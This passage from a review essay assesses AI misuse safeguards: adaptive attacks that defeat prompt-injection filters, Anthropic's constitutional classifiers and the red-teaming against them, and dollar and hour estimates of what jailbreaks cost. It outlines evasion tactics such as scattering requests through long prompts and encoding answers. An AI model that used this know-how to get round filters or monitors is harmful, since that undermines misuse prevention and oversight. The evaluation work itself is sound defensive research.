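The contest also shows why the share of successful submissions is a poor measure of a filter. On five of six agent models, this share was higher with PromptGuard than without it, rising from 9.3% to 23.8% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. PromptGuard can only block text, so it is unlikely to have made the attacks easier. The contest offered prizes for the shortest successful attack, which encouraged people to keep submitting variations of one that already worked. Differences in who attempted each challenge could also have affected the rates.

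### How far the results carry over to jailbreaks

Kurakin and colleagues describe prompt injections and jailbreaks as fundamentally different problems with different threat models. Some of the differences make jailbreaks easier to filter.

An injected instruction may ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, and be harmful only because the user did not ask for it, whereas a request for help with a chemical weapon is harmful whoever makes it. Nasr and colleagues found that many successful injections did not look harmful, so a filter that judged the text out of context could not catch them without also flagging more harmless text.

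Disguising the attack is probably also a bigger handicap for jailbreaks than for the injections in these tests. A jailbreaker often needs a long, accurate answer, which disguise can spoil, while the injections needed the agent to take only a few simple actions.

Jailbreakers do have the advantage of seeing how the model responds. They are the users, so they receive every answer or refusal and can adjust the next attempt. Someone who plants an instruction on a web page may never find out how an agent responded to it. The detailed feedback in these tests is therefore closer to what jailbreakers get than to what many real injection attackers get.

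Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are classifiers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and the attacker searched for inputs outside that training data. A jailbreak filter trained the same way is vulnerable to the same search.

Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, a training method. Both are defences against jailbreaks, but neither is a detector. More direct evidence comes from Derya and Sunar, who beat the jailbreak detector JBShield on 47 of 100 requests. Adaptive attackers can therefore defeat jailbreak detectors too, but the 90% figures for injection filters do not predict how often.

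### Small classifiers and a large budget

Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, an early and small kind of language model. The version of PromptGuard used in the contest has 86 million weights, while the agents it protected were far larger. A larger classifier might recognise a harmful purpose in a wider range of disguised prompts. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about filters such as the classifiers Anthropic uses commercially, which also check the model's answers.

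But the detectors' size probably doesn't fully explain their failure. Data Sentinel uses a language model as its detector, and it also failed. Model Armor, a commercial product whose design Google has not published, did no better than Protect AI.

One could also object that few real attackers would make 800 queries per scenario with the help of a leading model. Nasr and colleagues reply that they were testing whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They accept that difficulty can provide real security, but only when an attack would need more computation than current technology allows, as in cryptography.

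A second reply is that most of the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' data used only a small part of the query budget. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median successful attack took 21 to 46 queries with a filter and 13 without one. Needing roughly two to four times as many queries is a minor obstacle for an automated attack. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they understate the effort needed against PIGuard. The search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect several separate runs to help more than one longer run.

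Access to the filter's score is a more serious concern, since ordinary users rarely have it. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested seven defences, including PIGuard, PromptGuard and Data Sentinel, against an attacker that received only the protected model's outputs. They trained a small attacking model, with 4 billion weights, on 100 examples from one benchmark.

Across 13 benchmarks, the defences that preserved the model's performance on ordinary tasks were easy to break, and those that resisted this attacker better also blocked a lot of harmless text. The filters therefore have the same trade-off against a weaker attacker that gets less feedback.

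Other researchers have found similar failures. Zhan, Fang and colleagues bypassed all eight defences they tested in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025), with success rates above 50%. In *WARD* (2026), a different set of adaptive attacks beat PromptGuard 92% of the time on average, so PromptGuard's poor results are not just a product of the particular search Nasr and colleagues used.

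*WARD* also presents a new filter, which its developers trained against attackers that kept adapting during training. In their tests, it caught nearly all injections that came with attacks aimed at the filter itself. There is some reason to expect this approach to work better. Nasr and colleagues point out that in image research, training against a fixed set of attacks failed, and only training that kept producing new attacks gave meaningful robustness, though only against the kinds of attack used in training. Data Sentinel's developers also trained their detector against adapting attacks and reported excellent results, but it then failed against an outside team, so *WARD*'s filter needs an outside test as well.

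Despite these failures, Nasr and colleagues consider filters a useful but limited part of a defence, because they are easy to install and can block unsophisticated attackers. In their tests, however, only some filters helped against the fixed attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the attack's success rate from 30% to zero and Protect AI halved it, but PromptGuard and Model Armor made almost no difference. A developer who wants a filter mainly to stop casual attackers can use a static test to check whether it does, and should also measure how many ordinary tasks it disrupts.

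### Adapting over several rounds

An attacker can succeed by learning from its failures or simply by trying many times. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates these two explanations using a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one model tries to make another break a rule, for example by revealing a password or approving unsafe code. The attacking model has up to 15 rounds and keeps a record of its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of the previous ones.

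Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, in 945 contests. The models had no filters, so the benchmark measures how much adaptation helps an attacker, not how well any detector works.

| Defending model | Attacks that succeed in round 1 | Attacks that succeed within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

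If testing had stopped after the first round, all three models would have looked almost perfectly secure. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so the final figures are not upper limits.

The table alone doesn't prove that the attackers learned anything. An attacker with a 1% chance on each of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 14% of the time, so repetition could account for most of the increase for Gemini. Jain, Hartmann and Li therefore ran a control on three of the scenarios. Attackers that could use their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no record of them succeeded in none of 36. The sample is small, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

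Jain, Hartmann and Li also replayed 62 successful attack sequences, three times against each of the three models. The sequences worked again in 67% of trials on the model they had beaten before, but in only 12% of trials on the other two. Attacks adapted to one model often fail on another, which helps explain why published lists of attacks make defences look strong. Even on the original model, a third of the replays failed, so a tester who tries each attack only once will miss some that can work.

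The defender can also benefit from memory. In another experiment on three scenarios, attacks succeeded in 31 of 54 contests when the defending model had no memory of earlier rounds, and in 17 of 54 when it did. When the researchers rewrote the attacker's instructions to suit a defender with memory, the attacker succeeded in 8 of 54. Better-suited instructions should not lower the success rate, so the new ones were probably poor, and the 8 successes may understate what a skilled attacker could achieve. A filter that considers a user's earlier attempts might gain a similar advantage, but this experiment did not include one.

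## Training classifiers from written rules instead of attack examples

PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector were trained on known attacks, and attackers beat them by searching for inputs unlike those attacks. A developer can instead train a detector to recognise the forbidden subject. This approach gives the strongest reason to expect a detector to generalise, because someone who wants help with a chemical weapon needs information about chemical weapons however they disguise the request. A detector that recognises the subject in any wording should therefore catch disguises its developer has never seen.

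Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, built its filters on this idea. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes the method. The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules for which content the classifier should block and which it should allow.

### From rules to training data

The rules describe kinds of content rather than kinds of attack. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring, producing and weaponising certain internationally controlled chemicals. The much longer harmless list includes school chemistry and common medicines, but also crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because this classifier covers only chemical weapons.

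Sharma and colleagues turned the rules into classifiers in five steps:

1. A language model without refusal training writes requests that span the categories on both lists.
2. The same model writes harmful and harmless answers to the requests, and another model removes any refusals.
3. Automated tools reword and translate the examples, vary the instructions around them, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
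4. The team adds a pool of ordinary harmless requests and answers.
5. The team fine-tunes one language model to classify inputs and another to classify outputs.

The method still uses known attacks in its third step. But at least for the prototype, the team disguised harmless examples as well as harmful ones, which makes a disguise less useful as a sign of harm. As a deliberate exception, they trained the input classifier to block any attempt to set up a code with the model, whatever the content, because the output classifier might be unable to read an answer written in that code.

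The rules describing harmless content mattered as much as those describing harmful content. Adding examples generated from the harmless-content rules improved the classifiers' robustness to jailbreaks by more than 40% at the same false-positive rate. This is probably because a classifier trained on harmless chemistry gives it lower scores, so the developer can lower the blocking threshold and catch more attacks without blocking more harmless requests.

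### Stopping an answer partway

The output classifier scores the answer after every token, so the system can stop a harmful answer before it is complete. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \sum_{T'=1}^{T}\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\,p_{T'}\big)$$

where *y* is 1 if the full answer of *T* tokens is harmful and 0 if not, and *p<sub>T'</sub>* is the predicted probability of harm after *T'* tokens. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the correct label. The first term keeps the model practising ordinary text prediction, which helps prevent it from fitting the examples too narrowly.

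A system that has stopped an answer cannot take the decision back, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. If the scores run 0.1, 0.8, 0.3 and the threshold is 0.7, the answer ends at the second token and the 0.3 is irrelevant. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training by defining

$$p_{T'} = (1-\omega)\,s_{T'} + \omega\max_{\tau\le T'} s_\tau$$

where *s* is the raw score at each token. They raised ω gradually from 0 to 1, because training on the maximum from the start can be unstable.

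Some text reaches the user before the output classifier stops an answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, but 117 of the blocked answers (1.17% of all attempts) already contained harmful content when the classifier cut them off.

### The prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. The prototype's rules covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying to break it. They knew the system's architecture, and for most of the programme they could revise a submission once after learning which of its answers had passed.

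The goal was to find a universal jailbreak, which Sharma and colleagues defined for this test as one technique that gets answers to all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. None of the 113 reports described one. No report contained answers to more than five questions in detail similar to the unrestricted model's.

The programmer Simon Willison objected at the time that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. In nine of the reports, the model answered more than six of the ten questions at half detail. Cunningham and colleagues later described a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions, which would include these nine. But in many of the best-scoring reports, the attackers exploited the automatic grader. Some reworded the question until it was nearly harmless, and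 others got the model to produce very long answers that gained points through length.

Sharma and colleagues defend the stricter bar by arguing that a weapon takes many steps and an amateur needs good help with nearly all of them. In their illustrative model, each step succeeds 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. They assume that an attacker facing the prototype gets full detail on 60% of the steps and half detail on the rest, which matches their best participant. For a process with *N* steps, the filter then reduces the chance of success by a factor of

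$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.6\times 0.95+0.4\times 0.5}\right)^{N}\approx 1.23^{N}$$

The factor is more than 30,000 with 50 steps (about 100,000 in their own simulation), but only about 3 with five steps. The model also assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody recovers from a mistake, whereas a real user can ask again. It is a good argument that partial leaks matter less for long projects, but it barely applies to short ones.

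The larger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service. No company could run such a filter, so the 3,000 hours of red teaming are evidence of what the method can achieve when usability hardly matters.

In a random sample of prompts from the bounty, about 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards, 14% against a model trained to refuse, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The first figure is probably low because participants, in trying to evade the filter, often altered their questions so much that the answers no longer gave the forbidden help.

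### The version for chemical weapons

To build a usable system, Sharma and colleagues wrote new rules limited to chemical weapons, expanded the harmless list and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They tested this version with automatically generated jailbreaks instead of a bounty. Of these, 5,681 used techniques and text changes absent from the training data, some of them designed to get past earlier classifiers. The team removed prompts that failed even on an unrestricted model, so blocking useless attacks did not count as a success.

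The jailbreak success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. To count as a success, a jailbreak had to produce an answer that covered at least a quarter of the topics in an unrestricted answer. This is the best evidence so far of generalisation to new families of attack, with two reservations. Sharma and colleagues report the result for held-out jailbreaks, but Anthropic's announcement of the method (2025) gives the same figures for all 10,000 generated prompts, some of which may have used familiar techniques. The team also chose the classifiers' thresholds using a jailbreak dataset that included the held-out prompts, selecting those that caught the most prompts within limits on false positives.

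Several details suggest that the classifiers had learned something about the subject. Detection generally improved as the team added more kinds of rewording to the training data, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. The output classifier did better on held-out jailbreaks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues note that only the prompts used new techniques, so the answers may have been familiar. They also suspect that these jailbreaks damaged the answers in ways that looked suspicious. Both explanations fit the earlier argument that new attacks have a harder time getting past a filter on answers than a filter on prompts.

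The classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from chance, and increased computation by 23.7%. Specialists face many more refusals than the average user, because the classifiers wrongly flagged 26% of chemistry questions from a graduate-level test, compared with 1.5% from a standard exam-style test. Larger classifiers that were equally robust made fewer of these mistakes, so part of the problem is that small models do not understand difficult chemistry well enough to judge it.

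### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a Claude model guarded by classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content. To succeed, participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and roughly 3,700 hours of work.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that worked on all eight questions, and that another was a borderline case. The other two also got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their jailbreaks did not meet the contest's criteria.

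The conditions favoured the attackers in some ways. They found out at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real criminal could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but it could have updated a commercial system after the first success. Even so, the held-out result should not be read as robustness to adaptive attacks, because people who could keep trying against a fixed filter took less than a week to find a technique that worked on every question.

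### Reading the whole exchange

In further testing, Cunningham and colleagues found two weaknesses in the first generation of classifiers. Some attackers scattered a request through a long, innocent-looking prompt so that the input classifier did not recognise it. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only to someone who had read the prompt. The output classifier did not receive the prompt, so it could not recognise such an answer, however well it was trained on the subject.

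The second generation, published by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. The team needed no new training method, because the existing input classifier worked well when they also gave it the answer as it was being generated.

The team measured the improvement by counting "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model. Red-teamers found 13 in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt first-generation system and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, as did one of the two.

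The rate per attempt fell by more than half, but the counts are small. If the two systems were equally easy to break, chance alone would produce a gap this large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models. The argument for giving the classifier the prompt is more convincing than this comparison.

### A cheap first stage

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the first-generation filters. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of it, one that costs about a third as much to run and passes roughly a tenth of the traffic to the stronger classifier. If running the stronger classifier on everything costs 1, the pair costs

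$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1\times 1 \approx 0.43$$

Many false alarms from the small classifier are acceptable because the exchanges it flags go to a stronger classifier for a second check instead of being refused. But an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the stronger one, so the team set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming.

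In the calculation above, the small classifier accounts for 77% of the computation. The final system replaces it with an activation probe, which adds almost none. The probe is awkward to train because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph.

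Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by first averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot trigger a block. They then weight the training penalty at each position *t* by

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

where *z̄<sub>t</sub>* is the averaged score, with higher values meaning more likely harmful, and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and scores of −4, −4 and 3, the third position gets 99.8% of the weight. The shared harmless opening then hardly affects training, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange brings a heavy penalty.

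The attack success rate against the probe was about 1.4% on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose work the team had kept out of training. This nearly matched a full classifier built from a small Claude model, though the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two ordinary classifiers. Since the team held out particular red-teamers rather than attack techniques, these results are better evidence about new prompts than about new attack families.

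When the probe in the final system passes an exchange to the classifier, the system bases its decision on a weighted sum of their scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Anthropic argues that probes are also harder to fool, because an attacker has less control over a model's internal activations than over its answers. The recorded attacks cannot test this, since nobody designed them against the probe. Derya and Sunar's results against JBShield show that attackers with full access can defeat a detector that uses activations, although Anthropic's customers do not have that access.

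### How strong the second generation is

The table compares the four systems. Computation covers the safeguards only, relative to the rebuilt first generation.

| System | Computation | High-risk attacks found | Attempts | Attacks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
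| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is in computation. The final system needs about one-fortieth as much as the exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new design. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% in the 2025 version to 0.05%, but the rebuilt first-generation system already refused only 0.073%. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

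Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system. None found an attack that got answers to all eight questions at least half as detailed as an undefended model's. This is a good result, but the test was smaller than the earlier ones. If such attacks were as rare as they had been on the rebuilt first generation, 198,000 attempts would turn up none about a third of the time. The team had also replaced four of the eight questions and changed the rewards, so the rows of the table are not a controlled comparison.

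Results for the system with two classifiers in sequence depended on who tested it. Participants in the bounty found no universal jailbreak, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found some universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* that an automated attack had succeeded against such classifiers. Anthropic then built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with the human participants in its bounties on three generations of its biological-weapons classifiers. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 pairings of a question with a classifier, and took no more than two days. The company has not published how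 much forbidden detail these attacks obtained. But if a program can match or beat months of bounty work in two days, the absence of a universal jailbreak after 1,700 hours of human effort is weaker evidence of robustness than it seemed in January.

### What written rules can and cannot cover

Classifiers trained from written rules seem to catch new wordings well. The chemical-weapons version of Anthropic's classifiers stopped most attacks that used unfamiliar techniques and refused few ordinary requests. The detectors that Tehabsim and colleagues tested missed far more attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The studies measure different things, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is consistent with the theory that written rules help with unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic's classifiers also had the advantage of covering a narrow subject that few ordinary users ask about.

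That advantage disappears outside the subject the rules cover. The chemical-weapons rules list building bombs and writing ransomware as harmless, so a classifier that follows them perfectly will let such requests through. A developer can add a subject by writing new rules, without waiting for examples of attacks, but each subject needs its own harmless list and tests. In areas such as cybersecurity, where an attacker and a defender can make the same request, a classifier can't distinguish them by content alone, however the rules are worded.

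The rules also make attacks harder to find, but not impossible. Most participants in the bounties and the public challenge failed, which matters if the likely attacker is an amateur with limited time. The record against skilled and persistent attackers is much weaker, and Anthropic (2026) says in its safety roadmap that it cannot guarantee any specific level of effectiveness against future ones.

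A good classifier also cannot make up for mistakes in the system around it. During the first bounty, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look like a universal jailbreak. A larger lapse became known in August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the biological-weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' exchanges for 11 months. Tests of a classifier's accuracy cannot reveal this kind of gap, so the developer has to check separately that the filter is running on all the traffic it should cover.

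### Watching for patterns across many requests

A classifier that evaluates each exchange separately takes no account of an attacker's earlier attempts. UK AISI therefore recommends that defenders also look for suspicious patterns across many interactions and use several layers of defence, so that the outcome doesn't depend on any single component.

Counting a customer's blocked requests can help reveal attempts to jailbreak a model. If a filter wrongly flags 0.05% of ordinary requests, a customer who sends 1,000 of them will get 0.5 false alarms on average. If false alarms were independent, the chance of ten or more would be less than one in a billion, while someone refining a jailbreak by trial and error could easily have hundreds of requests blocked. In practice they are not independent, because a chemist who asks one question that the filter wrongly flags will ask more. A developer would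 therefore need people to review accounts with many blocked requests, and some way to exempt legitimate specialists. Anthropic has manually vetted some organisations and given them access without these classifiers.

Monitoring of this kind can use signals that are too unreliable for blocking. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude adds a short safety assessment after each of its responses. The user's conversation does not depend on these assessments. At a 1% false-positive rate, the assessments by Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of those it gave high priority. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, which may itself be wrong. A 1% rate would be 20 times the refusal rate of the final filter, but a false alarm here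 takes a reviewer's time and does not interrupt a user. Anthropic says the method has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed.

Looking across requests is also the natural defense against a user who splits a forbidden task across separate conversations, a problem Glukhov and colleagues raised. It works only if the defender can connect the parts, which an attacker can make harder by spreading them over several accounts. Anthropic aims to build a system by January 2027 that investigates patterns across many users with little or no human involvement, starting with cyberattacks.

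Such monitoring requires records, but some business customers have agreements under which Anthropic stores none of their conversations. A tool that entered public testing in November 2026 tries to work around this limit. It looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

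Pattern monitoring works best against people who are still searching for a jailbreak. Someone who copies a finished one may need only a few requests, none of them blocked, which leaves little to detect. To catch these cases, a developer has to learn of the jailbreak some other way. Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of circulating jailbreaks.

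## Estimating the cost of breaking a deployed safeguard

Testers of deployed safeguards estimate how many hours or dollars an attacker would need to find a working jailbreak. They learn very little from asking only whether one exists, because nearly all commercial models can be jailbroken. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had broken every model it had tried. The effort required still matters, because a system that takes a week of expert work to break offers much more protection than one that can be broken in ten minutes.

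Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not consider the cost of attacks, because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all. A developer who sells access to a model has good reasons to measure that cost. If it rises from one version to the next, the safeguards are probably improving. An amateur may give up on an attack that would take a specialist several days to find, and a long search gives account monitoring more chances to catch the attacker. The public benefits less than the developer, since an attacker who fails on one model can move to a weaker one.

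### Hours of expert work

The best-known timings come from *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Xander Davies dated December 1, 2025. His team at the institute looks for universal jailbreaks, which he defines as jailbreaks that let a user carry out a harmful process requiring many exchanges with the model. The table shows how long the team took to find one.

| Comparison | Shorter time | Longer time |
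|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | 10 minutes (older model) | Over 7 hours (newer model) |
| Two subjects on the same model | 10 minutes (other harmful requests) | About 5 hours (biological misuse) |
| Latest models from different developers | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

In the first comparison, attack time rose about 42-fold, from 10 minutes to seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* probably describes the same result when it reports a roughly 40-fold improvement. Some of the rise may come from the choice of attack. The team broke the older model with a public attack it already knew, so the 10 minutes cover only applying it, while the seven hours presumably include searching for a new one.

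The second comparison is better evidence that safeguards matter, because the model is the same in both cases. Its developer had put extra work into a narrow set of biological requests and much less into everything else. This uneven effort also helps explain why public claims about jailbreaks conflict. A company can truthfully report strong protection against biological misuse while users post harmful answers on other topics from the same model.

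Davies attributes the progress to investment by developers, and finds little sign that models become hard to jailbreak just by becoming more capable. In a competition that the institute ran with Grey Swan AI, a model's score on a graduate-level science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. He also reports much less progress on models whose weights are public, since attackers can remove the guardrails.

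Davies calls time a rough metric. His team had two years of practice, so most attackers would take longer, and the team itself might be faster next time. Luck also affects the time. If success were equally likely in every hour of work, a model that took five hours to break on average would still be broken within 30 minutes about one time in ten. The gap between developers in the last row could therefore be smaller than it looks.

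The UK AI Security Institute had not announced any newer timings on its research blog by November 23, 2026. Hours of human work also account for less of the resources an attack requires when a program does the searching, as in the institute's Boundary Point Jailbreaking.

### Dollars of automated search

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, measures robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), Timm, Struppek and colleagues compared four commercial models: SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They attacked each model through its public programming interface, so the results cover the model together with any filters its developer had in place.

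Timm and colleagues built their attacks from 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three are basic ways of presenting a harmful request. The rest add to the prompt, change its form or follow up on the model's answer. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random and had one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 from general experience, without tailoring them to any model.

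They tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they used three stages, and judged each combination separately for each model and domain:

1. Try the combination on eight requests, and keep it if at least four succeed.
2. Try it on 24 other requests, and keep it if at least half succeed.
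3. Try it on all 72 requests, and call it universal if at least 75% succeed.

A combination needed to pass in only one domain to count.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random samples | In 500 expert-guided samples | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

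On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the expert's experience could therefore expect to find a working jailbreak within the first two or three combinations, probably for much less than the published prices. The expert's attacks worked best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also found.

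Newer models were not always safer. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates one result by describing the $58 attack on Grok 4.5 as working across every domain. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, and neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology.

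### How the prices are calculated

The $58 and $278 are averages, the total spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that Timm and colleagues spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The prices differ mostly because working jailbreaks were more common on Grok 4.5.

A real attacker can stop after finding one. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes the combinations in random order and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues to 103 requests, which is enough to distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time. The expected cost is

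$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{N}{\sum_v s_v q_v}\times R$$

where *c̄* is the average price of one attempt, *s̄* is the average chance that a combination passes the eight-request screen, and *N* is the number of combinations. For each combination *v*, *s<sub>v</sub>* is its chance of passing the screen and *q<sub>v</sub>* is its chance of passing the longer test. *R* is a correction for jailbreaks that closely resemble each other.

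Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and one combination in ten passes the screen. The attacker then makes 17.5 attempts per combination on average, which costs about 88 cents. If one combination in 50 passes both tests, the search costs about $44. If *R* is 2, the formula gives $88.

The correction overstates what an attacker who picks combinations at random would spend, because that attacker is just as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. Timm and colleagues argue that ten variations of one idea leave a model less exposed than ten different ideas. This is reasonable from the developer's side, since a single repair might stop all ten variations.

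The formula gives these costs:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | Over $14,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | Over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | Over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | Over $14,200 |

The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar estimates. Depending on how the attacker screens combinations, the median cost across domains ranges from $120 to $925 for Grok 4.5 and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Grok 4.5 is always cheaper to break. Grok 4.5's weakest domain also depends on the method. Cyber is the cheapest to break by simple averages, at $24, but by the formula it is the most expensive of the four domains where jailbreaks turned up.

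These prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, and they leave out the cost of replacing banned accounts. That omission matters little for Grok 4.5, where one random combination in 16 was universal and an attacker might need only a few hundred harmful requests. On a stronger model, the same search would take thousands of requests, nearly all of them refused, and account monitoring could easily detect that pattern.

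### What it means to find nothing

The $14,200 figure starts from the number of random samples that failed. Suppose a share *p* of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random samples include none of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of this happening is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/1000}\approx 0.003$$

So with 95% confidence, no more than about 0.3% of combinations are universal. This is the rule of three, in which the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of samples. The same rule applies to hours if the chance of success per hour stays constant. Red-teamers spent 1,700 hours on Anthropic's second-generation classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which would imply that finding one takes at least 570 hours on average.

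Even with a limit of 0.3%, a pool of 100 million combinations could contain up to 300,000 jailbreaks, although many would be near-copies of each other. The limit is also an average over all 23 basic ways of presenting a request. Timm and colleagues spread their samples evenly across these, so each way appeared in only about 43 combinations. Finding no jailbreaks in 43 samples is consistent with a success rate of almost 7% for that way of presenting a request.

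To estimate an attacker's effort from this limit, Timm and colleagues assume that about three of the 1,000 combinations would have worked, a rate of 0.3%. An attacker would then have to try about 334 combinations on average, though about one in four would succeed within the first 100.

The published limit of $14,200 also seems to assume that an attacker makes nearly all 103 requests for every combination. The limit is the same for an attacker who gives up on a combination after eight failed requests, even though that attacker should spend far less on a model that defeats almost every combination. If the limit does include nearly all 103 requests, an attacker who screened combinations would spend about a thirteenth as much, or $1,100. FAR.AI's announcement describes a gap of more than a hundredfold between the weakest and strongest models. By this calculation, the test shows a gap of only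 about five to eleven times in the domains where Grok 4.5 failed.

The true gap could be much larger, because this lower limit depends on how many samples the testers tried. If they had tried ten thousand and all had failed, the limit would have been ten times higher for the same models.

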